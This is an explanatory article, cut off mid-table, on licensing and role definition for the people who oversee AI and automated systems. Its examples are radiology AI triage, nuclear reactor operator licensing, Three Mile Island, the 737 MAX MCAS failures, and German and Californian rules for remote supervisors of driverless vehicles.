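# Operator Certification and Role Definition in High-Risk Decisions Made with AI

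## What operator certification and role definition are

Operator certification and role definition are two ways of governing people who make high-risk decisions with the help of machines. Certification is a formal finding, by an authorised body or an employer, that a person meets a stated standard of competence. A role definition states in writing what the person in a position must do, what they may decide, whom they answer to and what they are responsible for. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine relied on both long before artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators and employers now apply them to work that people share with AI systems, in settings where a wrong decision can kill, injure or ruin someone.

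Singapore General Hospital, for example, uses an AI tool called iScreen to look for bleeding in CT scans (detailed X-ray images) of the head, according to The Straits Times' *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans*. The tool takes about six minutes, while radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, take 30 minutes to an hour for urgent cases. When iScreen finds a suspected bleed, it texts the attending doctor and a neuroradiologist (a radiologist who specialises in the brain). The neuroradiologist then reads that scan before the others in the queue and reports the result.

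Certification concerns whether the neuroradiologist can read the scan and knows how the software tends to fail. Role definition specifies whether the neuroradiologist may overrule the software, who has to answer the text at three in the morning, and who can switch the software off if it starts missing bleeds.

On 3,475 scans from November and December 2025, it flagged 93.1% of real bleeds (its sensitivity). The other 6.9% were missed bleeds, not false alarms as the newspaper reports. About one in ten of the hospital's head scans shows bleeding, so it probably missed around two dozen bleeds in those two months. No text goes out for those patients, so somebody has to find the bleed by looking at the scan.

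*AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) describes a test at Northwell Health, an American hospital network that ran an AI tool silently on 3,856 scans while radiologists worked as usual. The software found 55 aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery wall) that the radiologists' reports had left out, and raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software missed. A hospital with similar results has good reason to use both, and must then decide what its radiologists need to know and what they are allowed to do.

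### Licences, certificates and approvals

The terms "licence" and "certification" are often confused, which matters because they carry different legal force. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes them by issuer. A government agency awards a licence, which gives legal authority to work in an occupation, while a non-governmental body issues a certification, which shows knowledge or skill. American states often refer to teachers' "certifications", but the Bureau counts these as licences because a state issues them and many teaching jobs legally require them. A practical test is whether someone may legally do the job without the document. A person who lacks a required licence may not, while a person who lacks a voluntary certificate may find it harder to get hired but breaks no law by working.

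Employer qualification resembles both but is weaker. The employer itself decides whether a worker is fit for a task, perhaps after an in-house course and some supervised shifts. That decision binds nobody outside the organisation, and the employer making it also needs to fill the shift. European law relies on employers in roughly this way for high-risk AI. In a summary included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

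System certification approves a machine, a software product or an organisation, not the individual operator. In the United States, the FDA, which regulates medical devices, has a product class for software that moves urgent scans up the queue. The rule for that class, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires evidence on the algorithm's accuracy and on whether clinicians reach urgent scans sooner, with results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. One manufacturer petitioned to loosen this kind of review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Software in this class may only sort scans and notify clinicians,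 who still make the diagnosis, so the product's approval assumes that the clinician is competent without checking.

### The parts of a full scheme

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is the current edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the public draft of that edition, sets out its parts in detail, and the final text keeps the same main headings. A certification scheme begins with a job analysis. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a summary from the Irish accreditation body, describes this as identifying the tasks and the competence each one needs, then confirming what the examination should cover and how often people should renew their certification. Certification therefore depends on something like a role definition from the start.

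A full scheme, of the sort that licensing authorities run for dangerous work, has these parts:

- Entry conditions, such as a medical degree or a period of experience.
- Training, which can itself be an entry condition. The ISO draft treats a body that both trains and certifies as a threat to impartiality, and normally bars trainers from examining their own pupils.
- An examination, which can be written, oral, practical or observational. For iScreen, a practical test might use scans that the software gets wrong.
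- Limits on scope. The certificate has to state which functions it covers. Licensing authorities can go further and require a type rating, an added qualification that extends a licence to a particular model of machine. One person can hold several.
- A recency requirement: the holder must have done the work, or passed a check, within a set period. The closest things in the ISO draft are monitoring between renewals and records of continuing satisfactory work.
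- Medical fitness, for instance vision or hearing, where the job depends on it.
- Renewal at an interval that takes account of changing technology and of the harm an incompetent person could do.
- Suspension and revocation.

A voluntary certificate and a licence differ most when they are revoked. Under the ISO draft, someone who loses a certificate must stop claiming to have it, but can keep working unless an employer or a law forbids it. Scope and renewal look like the awkward parts for AI, because a vendor can change a product with an update long before its user's certificate expires.

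### How the two tools are supposed to lower risk

Certification acts on the operator. Entry conditions and examinations keep out people who cannot do the work, and training improves those who get in. A licence also deters carelessness, because a careless holder can lose the licence and their livelihood with it. It can also help the holder refuse an instruction. For example, a radiologist whose manager wants scans signed off faster than anyone can read them can answer that signing them would put their licence at risk.

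Role definition sets the conditions a person works under. If the software reports a bleed and the radiologist sees none, a written role specifies in advance whose judgement prevails. If the patient is harmed, the written role also lets investigators find out who had to check what, and whether they did.

Traceability can backfire. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify the override. People held responsible for a system also need real power to override it, stop it or refuse to use it. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had one. This is evidence about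 how responsibility feels, not about whether the second group oversaw the drone better. Still, a role definition that makes people answerable for outcomes they have no power to change seems unlikely to produce the care it is meant to.

### Who oversees what

The radiologist is one of several people who could notice that a tool is failing. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework that covers them all, developed from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

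The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who do the job with it (the operators), and the rules they work under. For a head CT, the job is finding an acute bleed, the AI system is the software that highlights suspect regions, the operators are the clinicians who read the images, and the rules are the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over the task layer (the overseers), their goals, any tools that help them, and their own organisation. Overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene if they need to.

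Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into three types by what it addresses. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight with patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. Their head CT example illustrates each type as follows.

| Oversight | Who does it | What they need to know | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
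| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | How to read head CTs; the tool's intended use and typical failures | Ignore, correct or override an output; escalate a patient's case |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Clinical risk assessment, audit, incident investigation; the tool's limits | Narrow or suspend the tool's use; order updates or retraining |
| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Regulation, audit, safety evaluation | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

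If the software starts to miss bleeds on images from a new scanner, a radiologist may correct one miss without seeing the pattern. Only someone who collects the discrepancy reports can see it, and that person also has the power to suspend the tool. A licence for radiologists would cover the top row of the table but do little for the other two rows.

These are roles, so one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the software is an operator in the task layer and also an overseer when checking its output. Even the Gaube paper varies in who it names as overseer. The short version of its example names a senior radiologist and clinical safety officers, and the longer version adds the reporting radiologist, so a job title evidently doesn't determine who the overseer is. When the same researchers applied their template to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two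 designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other.

### What an overseer needs, and what a certificate can supply

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
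- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due.

On their account, the first three together make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. These are all matters of degree, and "effective" means effective enough for the context.

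Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions for good oversight. They take it to mean, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it, which makes the four conditions more likely to hold. This is awkward for certification, because examinations measure competence. A certificate is therefore evidence of only one contributor to good oversight, and the rest must be secured by other means.

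Epistemic access is the condition that certification supports best. An examination can establish that a radiologist knows calcium deposits can mislead the software, but it can't ensure that the confidence score on the screen is trustworthy in a given case or that the radiologist has time to look at it. Causal power comes mostly from outside the person, because a role definition grants permission to override the software, engineers build the override, and the hospital has to act on it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default.

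Operators need enough self-control to stay alert. A medical check can exclude some people who could never do so, but whoever draws up the roster is responsible for alertness in the tenth hour of a night shift. In some jobs, nearly everyone would struggle to stay alert. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

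Fitting intentions are harder to ensure. A code of conduct and the fear of losing a licence presumably help, but conflicting duties within a job can undermine their effect. For example, a manager may have to hire only the best-rated candidates and also guard against unfair ratings. A role definition is needed to separate those duties. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but that designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones.

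Sterz and colleagues give training a wider role than this division suggests. They think it could in principle support all four conditions, for example by teaching overseers to notice when their own attention is slipping. But their mapping is conceptual, and they say parts of it need considerable empirical research.

The hardest test for training is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a radiologist near the end of a long list reports a bleed because the software has marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood. The software marks nothing on the next scan, so the radiologist skims it and misses a real bleed. The radiologist could have read both scans correctly without the software. Sterz and colleagues explain that reliable systems make the problem worse, because it is rational to attend to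 other things when the machine is nearly always right, and a long run without bad consequences teaches carelessness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as expecting overseers of high-risk systems to remain alert to automation bias, but it is much less clear whether anyone can do so on demand.

### Four views

People who accept this still disagree about what to do with the radiologist and others in similar roles. One view is that a regulator should examine each overseer, license them for a particular system, retest them at intervals and remove those who fail. This assumes that overseeing AI is a skill that examiners can measure.

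Another approach is to have the organisation assign the oversight role. It picks its own overseers, but it must name them, train them, give them time and the power to stop the system, and answer for the result. Supporters tend to see overseers' lack of authority as a bigger problem than their lack of knowledge.

A third camp would rely less on the operator. It argues that if attention fails in ways no examination can fix, money is better spent on more reliable software, automatic limits, independent second checks and system certification.

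People who hold the last view distrust both certificates and job descriptions. They worry that either one can make matters worse by reassuring the public and by providing a qualified, named person to blame for an accident that nobody in that position could have prevented.

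## The case for licensing each operator: reactors, aircraft and air traffic control

Supporters of personal licences for AI overseers can point to jobs for which governments have examined people individually for decades. The reactor operator's job is probably the most instructive. A nuclear reactor at steady power mostly needs watching. When something does go wrong, which is rare, operators have to recognise it and respond within minutes, using skills they may have practised only on a simulator. Someone who oversees a reliable AI system is in much the same position, usually with far less preparation.

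The best argument for licensing operators starts from the rarity of emergencies. An employer can judge a welder by the welds, but a good reactor operator and a bad one may both have an uneventful year, so the employer can learn very little from their results about who would cope in an emergency. Someone has to simulate an emergency and watch how the operator responds. A regulator whose approval is required before anyone touches the controls can do this without the employer's need to fill the shift.

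In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactor operators under 10 CFR Part 55. NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* covers licensing from a first application to the loss of a licence.

### Getting a reactor licence

According to the NRC's 2022 background paper *Reactor Operator Licensing*, an applicant for a reactor operator's license needs several years of related experience, followed by extensive training in the classroom, on a simulator and on the job. The company that runs the plant designs this training from an analysis of the job and revises it based on how its operators later perform. Before applying, the trainee must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the balance that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away), either on the reactor or on a simulator of that plant.

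A person can apply only through the company, which has to request a test from the NRC in writing, certify the applicant's training and health, and show that it needs another operator.

The written examination has 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*. The questions sample 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures, and one subject includes how control and safety systems fail. Because the pass mark for operators is an overall score, an applicant could in principle pass with 15 wrong answers that are all about emergencies, which is one reason the practical test matters so much.

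That test consists of a walk through the plant and a simulator exercise. The applicant must identify alarms, explain what the instruments show, control the reactor in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, and know when to activate the site's emergency plan. Examiners also assess how well the applicant works within the control-room team.

The simulator must respond as the real plant would, both in normal operation and in the accidents it was built to reproduce. If trainees use it for their five control changes, it must model the physics of the plant's most recent fuel load. The company must keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use and correct any discrepancies.

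Companies draft about nine in ten reactor operator licensing examinations themselves, although the NRC must approve each one and its own examiners run every operating test. Applicants who fail can reapply after two months, but they must wait six months after a second refusal and two years after any later one.

### Keeping it

A reactor operator's licence normally covers one plant, and only the controls listed on it. An operator who leaves for another company's reactor loses the old licence and needs a new one, though the NRC can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

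eCFR's *Title 10*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the rules, sets the recency requirement at seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Shifts count only if the operator works in a post that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so just being present in the control room is not enough. The requirement is modest, since seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, or about a tenth of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague before resuming alone. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

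Every operator also goes through a requalification programme in cycles of at most 24 months. Each cycle includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators take an operating test every year. Part 55 has a default list of situations they must practise. They practise some every year, such as a loss of coolant or of electrical power, and others every two years, such as a failed instrument, control rods that will not move, and the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity. They can practise most of these on a simulator. A company may replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis if the NRC approves.

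The entry on automatic control systems is the most worth borrowing for AI. It requires operators to practise on a schedule for failures of the automation, even if their plant has never had one. (Skills also fade when a machine does the work, which is a separate problem.) For radiologists who use iScreen, the Singapore hospital's bleed detector, the equivalent would be regular practice on scans that the software had got wrong.

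Reactor operators have a medical examination every two years. If one develops a permanent condition that makes them unfit, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis, and the agency can then add conditions to the licence rather than withdraw it. Operators must also take drug and alcohol tests and report any felony conviction.

The licence expires after six years. To renew it, the operator supplies evidence of experience, including roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, and the company certifies that the operator has worked safely and competently. The NRC reviews the operator's record, including any notices of violation or letters of reprimand. Section 55.61 also lets it revoke, suspend or modify a licence before renewal is due, for a false statement in an application, for breaking the rules, or for conduct that it considers a hazard to safe operation.

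The employer writes and runs the requalification tests, vouches for its operators' health and certifies their competence at renewal. The NRC inspects each requalification programme every other year and can set its own tests. The American system therefore combines personal licensing with supervised employer responsibility, and a similar licence for AI overseers would require employers capable of testing operators and vouching for them.

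The rules may soon change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from February, gave April as the estimated date for a proposed revision of Part 55. But the agency's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists eight parts of the code for amendment, and Part 55 is not among them. The agency finalised a separate framework for advanced reactors in March, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). That framework sets lighter requirements for designs that need no operator action to stay safe.

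### Who may decide what in the control room

Part 55 creates two licences, operator and senior operator. An operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other licensed people in working them. Anyone the company makes responsible for directing licensed operators needs a licence, so an unlicensed plant manager cannot lawfully give an operator orders about the controls. The main exceptions to the licence requirement are for trainees, who may use the controls while a licensed person is present and directing them, and for people who load or unload fuel under a senior operator.

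The NRC's examinations follow the same division. Senior applicants answer another 25 questions, which test them on the decisions that only senior operators may take. They must score at least 70% on those questions, as well as 80% overall. The extra subjects include the limits in the plant's own licence, the reasons for those limits, and how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure. The operating test is also more rigorous for senior applicants.

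Section 50.54 of the same title also requires a licensed person to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, the company may depart from the conditions of its licence if it must do so immediately to protect the public, but a senior operator, at minimum, has to approve. The law therefore settles in advance who may approve a departure from the licence, while most organisations that use AI have no rule this clear. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the role definition gives the operator causal power and the examination provides some of the knowledge needed to use it well, and neither would be much use without the other.

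### Pilots, controllers and ships' officers

Three other occupations have long-established licences with the same basic parts. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules for airline pilots, which are in Parts 61 and 121 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA calls the pilot's document a "certificate", but pilots may not fly for an airline without it, so it is a licence in the sense used here. European Union Regulation 2015/340 governs air traffic controllers. Ships' officers are licensed under a 1978 treaty, the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), which national authorities apply.

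| Feature | Airline pilots (US) | Air traffic controllers (EU) | Ships' officers (STCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A type rating for each type of jet or large aircraft | A rating for the kind of control, plus an endorsement for particular sectors or positions at one unit | Rank, with limits such as ship size, engine power or sailing area |
| Entry | Normally 1,500 flying hours; written and practical tests | Initial training and examinations, then supervised work and assessment at the unit | For a junior deck officer on a larger ship, usually 12 months at sea in an approved programme, plus assessment |
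| Recent work | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Minimum hours set by the unit; no gap longer than 90 days | 12 months at sea in five years, or an alternative such as three months in the last six |
| Regular checks | Captains: a proficiency check every year, with simulator training or another check in between | Refresher training, and an assessment before each renewal | Proof of continued competence every five years; no routine simulator check |
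| Medical | Captains: every year, or every six months from age 40 | Every two years, or every year from age 40 | At least every two years |
| Expiry | None, but a pilot who misses the checks may not fly for the airline | Unit endorsement lasts three years at most | Five years |
| Withdrawal | FAA can suspend or revoke | National authority can suspend or revoke | Issuing country can suspend or cancel |

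Airlines can also win FAA approval for training programmes with different intervals, and many of the large ones have done so.

The licences differ most in scope. A controller's endorsement is nearly as narrow as a reactor licence, because knowledge of one sector's airspace, traffic and equipment doesn't transfer well to another. Pilots can take a type rating from airline to airline, since aircraft of the same type are much alike. Ships' officers have the broadest permission. They can join a vessel whose bridge equipment they have never seen, and the shipping company is responsible for familiarising them with it.

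A licence for AI overseers could follow any of these patterns. A licence for "radiology software" would be cheap and portable, like an STCW certificate, but it wouldn't guarantee that the holder could oversee a particular product. A licence for iScreen as installed at Singapore General Hospital would give more assurance, though the holder would have to qualify again after changing jobs. The high-hazard industries mostly chose narrow licences. They use few models of machine and keep them for decades, so narrow licensing cost them less than it would cost a hospital with a dozen AI products.

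### Three Mile Island: licensed operators, missing training

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed.

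The instruments then showed a combination of readings that the operators had not learned to interpret. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser (the tank that regulates pressure) was rising, which suggested too much water. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill, so within minutes they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and were supplying water the core needed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours before somebody closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

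The four men in charge of Unit 2 that night all held NRC licences. According to a history of operator training that the NRC hosts, their performance was a major contributor to the accident's severity, because they misread the signs of a leak and took no action to cool the core for several hours. The case is uncomfortable for anyone interested in human oversight of automation, because the automatic system was right and trained people with full authority overrode it.

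President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), called the operators' training "greatly deficient". Training at the plant may have been adequate for normal running, the commission found, but it paid too little attention to serious accidents and to the principles of reactor safety. Several of the detailed findings concern the licence itself:

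- The training programme met the NRC's standards, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average in its licensing tests.
- Candidates could fail the parts on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass on their average.
- The NRC set no minimum level of education for operators.
- Simulator sessions did not prepare operators for several failures at once. The simulator they used, which belonged to the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, could not even show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

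The crew had done better than most under the licensing system, but it had not tested what they turned out to need.

Others in the industry already had the knowledge that the operators in Pennsylvania lacked. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and came to little harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to send operators clear instructions, 13 months before the accident, but it never did. According to the NRC-hosted history, a reviewer named Remick had also questioned before the accident whether the examinations fully addressed what mattered most for safe operation.

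The commission blamed the operators in part, but it also criticised the control room's design, the confusing procedures, the companies involved and the NRC. The reforms were similarly broad. The NRC lists revamped training and staffing requirements for operators, better instruments, stronger plant equipment and fitness-for-duty programmes among the major changes. According to another NRC record, the agency proposed a fitness-for-duty rule in August 1982 that would require plants to observe workers' behaviour for signs of unfitness. In 1980 the agency raised the pass mark for the written examination from 70% to 80%, with a minimum of 70% in each category. In 1982 Congress directed it by law to write rules on training, including requalification tests on simulators. Much of the present Part 55 dates from a 1987 rewrite.

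According to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident, and in 1985 the institute set up an academy to accredit plants' training programmes. Plant performance has improved steadily since then, which NEI, the industry's trade association, takes as proof of the institute's effect. That is hard to accept, because valves, instruments and operator training all improved over the same years, and the plants' record alone can't show how much each contributed. The reforms do show that a licensing system can be changed to reflect what an accident taught. Under the default programme, operators must now rehearse a loss of coolant every year on a simulator that must reproduce the plant's response.

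### The 737 MAX: type-rated pilots, undisclosed software

The second failure involved the automation itself. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To make the new model handle like the old ones, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could act repeatedly.

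The MAX shared a type rating with earlier 737s. Pilots who already flew those needed only "differences training", and the FAA accepted a short course on a computer or tablet, with no simulator session. This was very important to Boeing's sales. In a September 2020 report, the House of Representatives' transport committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

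In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave its MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed because it believed the software would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds too. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that determined pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

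On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors. They included reliance on one sensor, incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond, and the absence of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for pilots to respond properly.

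Boeing and the FAA had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already knew how to handle, and would switch off the electric trim motor. Standard guidance allowed about four seconds for this. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board said in September 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered all the other alarms that the same sensor fault would set off, which would compete for the pilots' attention.

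After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots written instructions for the fault, and Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX still crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the electric trim, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They appear to have switched the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had received a bulletin describing the procedure but had not learned in a simulator how hard the wheel would be to turn.

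Some people place more weight on the pilots. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the evening before the crash, and that evening's crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the trim and landed safely. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report neglected the crew's performance, including the excessive speed. Better airmanship might have saved either flight, but that does little to defend the type rating. A licensing check is supposed to establish that ordinary qualified pilots can handle the aircraft's foreseeable failures, and nobody had checked whether they could handle this one.

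The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. Before flying the aircraft, every MAX pilot had to complete new ground training and a session in a MAX simulator. The exercises included MCAS activating near a stall, a runaway stabiliser that each pilot had to correct with the manual wheel, and a false sensor reading on take-off that made the airspeed displays unreliable. Boeing had already had to correct the simulator software, which had not accurately reproduced some flight conditions, including the force needed to turn the wheel. Training was only one part of the remedy, and perhaps not the largest, because Boeing also changed the aircraft. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft's angle becomes too steep, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

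### When the automation changes

The pilots and reactor operators had valid licences, and most had probably earned them honestly. But a licence shows competence only in what the syllabus covers. The syllabus at Three Mile Island omitted a kind of accident that the manufacturer's engineers already knew about. The syllabus for the Boeing 737 MAX omitted an automated system because Boeing had asked for it to be left out.

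This is a reason to retrain operators when the machine changes, as well as at fixed intervals. Renewing a licence every six years would not have helped a MAX pilot, and neither would a check every six months in a simulator for the older 737. Some licensing systems already link training to such changes. Part 55's default programme requires operators to know about changes to their plant's design and procedures. Under the European rules for air traffic controllers, a unit that changes its equipment or procedures has to consider whether its controllers need conversion training, and those who need it must complete it before working with the new equipment or procedures.

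Retesting everyone after every change would be impractical, particularly for software that changes monthly. For aircraft, the FAA uses five levels of differences training, from reading a handout to flying the aircraft or a full simulator. A hospital regulator could do something similar, requiring a written notice for a new screen layout and a fresh set of test scans for a retrained model. But the MAX had been through this procedure and received the second-lowest level. The scale works only if the person who applies it knows what has changed and has no stake in the result. The manufacturer knew what had changed but had a stake in the result. After the crashes, in December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

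Disclosure is more limited for AI than it was for MCAS. Boeing's engineers wrote MCAS line by line and could have told pilots what it would do when its sensor failed. The developer of a system trained on data often can't do this, but can report error rates and known weaknesses, such as calcium deposits that resemble blood on a head scan. An examiner can build a test from those. For failures nobody has found yet, a licence can at most require that operators practise noticing when something is wrong and have permission to stop.

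## Licensing the people who supervise driverless vehicles

Most people who supervise driverless vehicles have no driving controls, unlike reactor operators and pilots, who also spend much of their time watching but have controls in front of them. They work in offices, sometimes on another continent, and help when a car gets stuck or can't identify something in its surroundings. Lawmakers have had to decide whether to treat them as drivers, engineers or help-desk workers, since each job calls for different qualifications. Germany, California and the United Kingdom have made different choices.

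### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, provided they stay within an area that the authorities have approved. The detailed rules followed in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry ordinance usually called the AFGBV. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", whom the Road Traffic Act defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. Section 14 of the ordinance sets four conditions for the job:

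- A degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or a state technician's qualification in one of those fields.
- The manufacturer's training course on that vehicle.
- A driving licence of the class that the vehicle requires.
- Reliability, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and extracts from the drivers' registers. More than three points rule a person out. (Germany withdraws an ordinary driving licence at eight.)

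The supervisor may pass work to assistants if the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, agrees. Assistants need no degree, but they must have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it. The course ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated faults. Assistants who approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need the right class of driving licence.

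The yearly test has a similar purpose to the reactor operator's scheduled practice for failed automation, but as written it applies only to the assistants. The supervisor takes the manufacturer's course once, and section 14 sets no date for another. Engineers' skills fade too, though the drafters may have assumed that an engineer would keep up.

Some duties stay with the supervisor. When a vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop (its "minimal-risk condition"), the supervisor must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before letting the vehicle set off again. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until someone has fixed the defect. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road at once, and the supervisor then investigates using the stored data.

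The keeper submits the supervisor's papers when applying to operate in an area, must report any change of personnel immediately, and loses the approval if the staff stop meeting the conditions. The authority therefore vets each supervisor by name but does not examine them or issue them a licence, so they have no certificate to renew or lose. The manufacturer provides the vehicle-specific teaching and presumably the testing too, and combining the two creates the kind of conflict of interest that ISO's draft warns about.

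Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a February position paper from Germany's digital industry association, argues that section 14 combines several jobs and requires formal qualifications that have little to do with some of them. Bitkom thinks that a general degree doesn't prove someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that requiring one excludes capable people. It also thinks that requiring the technical supervisor to be a natural person will hold back large fleets. It wants a company to be able to fill the role, with employees carrying out the duties on its behalf.

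The point about degrees is persuasive. An engineering course may help someone work out why a car stopped, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a child on a dim video feed. The argument about scale is weaker, because section 14 already lets assistants without degrees do much of the work and sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor. Scale is more likely to be limited by the duties reserved for the supervisor, who must personally investigate every safe stop. Bitkom doesn't estimate how many engineers a fleet would need. A federal Act of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance, but section 14 still requires a natural person with one of the listed qualifications.

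### California's three roles

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists standards for remote staff among the main changes. The definitions are in the DMV's article on testing, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and also apply to a separate article on commercial service.

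A test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. The Uber employee whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a similar job. A remote driver is somewhere else and performs part or all of the "dynamic driving task" in real time, for instance by steering or braking. A remote assistant does not drive, but gives the vehicle information or advice when it encounters a situation it can't handle. The assistant can also set it a new goal or tell it to stop safely.

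The testing article sets these qualifications:

| Requirement | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Right class, held for three years | Right class, held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same as for a test driver | None stated |
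| State permit in the person's name | Yes | Yes | No |
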